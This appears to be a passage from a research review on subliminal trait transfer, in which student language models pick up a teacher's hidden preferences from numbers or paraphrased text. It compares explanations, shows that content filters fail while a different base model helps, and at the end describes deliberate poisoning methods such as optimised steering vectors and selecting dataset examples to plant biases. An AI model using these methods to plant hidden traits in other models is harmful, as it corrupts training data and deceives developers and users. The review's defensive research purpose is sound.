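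Hadley and Gultepe argue that a preference for owls changes the numbers a model generates mostly because of accidents in its weights, which copies of the model share but different models don't. The link could also be semantic, as when a model that favours cats writes more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. To test their explanation, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaning, but the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma, a small open model from Google, and 1.3 in Llama. They acknowledge that this shows the effect is sensitive to noise, but not that noise causes it in an ordinary model. Noisy models might also be easier to shift by fine-tuning.

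Hadley and Gultepe also dispute part of the steering-vector account. When they used a steering vector to bias the teacher, the student learned an almost identical vector at the same layer. When they used a system prompt instead, it didn't, although the preference transferred just as well or better. Training only a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers failed. The two groups used different models and found the vector in different ways. Blank and colleagues measured it when the model was about to write numbers, and in some tests applied it at every layer. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests to describe an animal, and trained a vector at one layer. A prompt may therefore act through a simple shift spread over several layers, or the models may behave differently.

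Zhao and Zhong trained student models on data from teachers that each had one of 30 preferences, then measured how much more probable all 30 answers had become. Related traits tended to rise together across five models and several kinds of training data, including numbers, chemical symbols and code. Training on data from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

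This pattern is hard to explain if the link between preferences and numbers is completely arbitrary. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that it is, arguing that prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar data. But the link could be impossible for a person to guess and still preserve some of the similarity between concepts. In Qwen, traits that shifted the number probabilities in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72 depending on the setting. The effect of a steering vector taken from the teacher's prompt predicted the pattern somewhat better than these shifts did, while measures based on ties between particular numbers and traits mostly had correlations below 0.2.

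The kernel account is less relevant to these disputes, because Li and colleagues derived it for small networks that match continuous outputs. Their test on Qwen fits one of its predictions, that unstructured data transfers traits more strongly than specialised data. Students chose cats in 91% of answers after training on random numbers, 63% after random gibberish and 34% after answers to medical questions. However, these kinds of text also differ in other ways, such as how freely the teacher can choose its next token. The claim that a large vocabulary lets the whole signal through is not convincing, because it treats a trained output layer as random and ignores that the student sees only sampled tokens.

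### What prevents the transfer

Filtering training data by content does not always prevent it from passing on a trait. Gisler and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects as faithfully as possible. They discarded any paraphrase that contained words related to the animal or that a second model judged less than almost perfectly faithful, then trained a student on the rest. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Compared with students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, these students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins, 11.1 for eagles, and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves. There was no statistically significant effect for owls.

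Sentences that contradicted the preference passed it on about as well. When the teacher paraphrased statements hostile to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The teacher had softened or reversed the hostility in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases, according to a further check. Gisler and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases, so subtle shifts in meaning are possible, but a developer who relies on automatic filters would miss these too.

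A filter that removes divergent tokens works better because it targets differences between models. However, it requires access to the teacher and to versions of the teacher with other preferences for comparison, which the buyer of a finished dataset would not have. Hadley and Gultepe looked for traces of the trait in how the original model responds to the data. The average gradient pointed towards the right animal for data from steered Gemma teachers, but less clearly for Llama and not at all for prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe also needed to know which animals to look for.

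Using a different base model is the best-supported protection. Blank and colleagues trained students of several sizes on the same numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love cats:

| Student | Chose cats before training | Chose cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (same as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
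| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the student with the teacher's own starting weights acquired the preference. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo also failed in both directions, for cats, dogs and tigers. Similarly, the first distilled images worked for one set of starting weights and poorly for others. Using a different base model does not protect against data that mentions the trait indirectly. Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary text that still contained associations with the trait after filtering. Changing the base model is also impractical for a developer who wants a model to improve by training on its own output.

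Changing the training settings is a poor safeguard. Training all the weights prevented the effect in two studies of open models, but the best LoRA rank varied by trait, and the studies' results for SGD conflict. Testing the student under a new system prompt can give false reassurance, because the preference may return under the system prompt used in training.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This is easier than finding the preference in the numbers, because the teacher openly shows its preference when asked. However, the tests have to be broad. Zhao and Zhong's results imply that checking the student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a larger change in a related one. Similarly, Nief and colleagues found that students of the wolf teacher often named the wolverine.

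### Accidental and deliberate transfer

In the number and paraphrase experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait but did nothing to make its output pass the trait on. A developer who generates training data with a model that has an unnoticed flaw could pass the flaw on in the same way. The experiments measured how the students answered questions, and the effect was sometimes very large. They do not establish how often such transfer happens in commercial training.

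Blank and colleagues describe two ways to cause this transfer deliberately. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) optimise a steering vector for the teacher so that its output transmits a bias more strongly. The teacher then writes its data in the usual way. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) select examples from an existing dataset so that a student trained on them acquires a bias that was not originally in the data. Both methods target behaviour without optimising the wording of a text.

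Thrush and colleagues went further and used the effect of training to change the texts themselves. With ordinary-looking text, they showed an effect only on GPT-2's weights. They also changed how well a model handled a language, but the texts they used were written in that language. They did not optimise ordinary-looking text until it produced a chosen hidden behaviour in the student.
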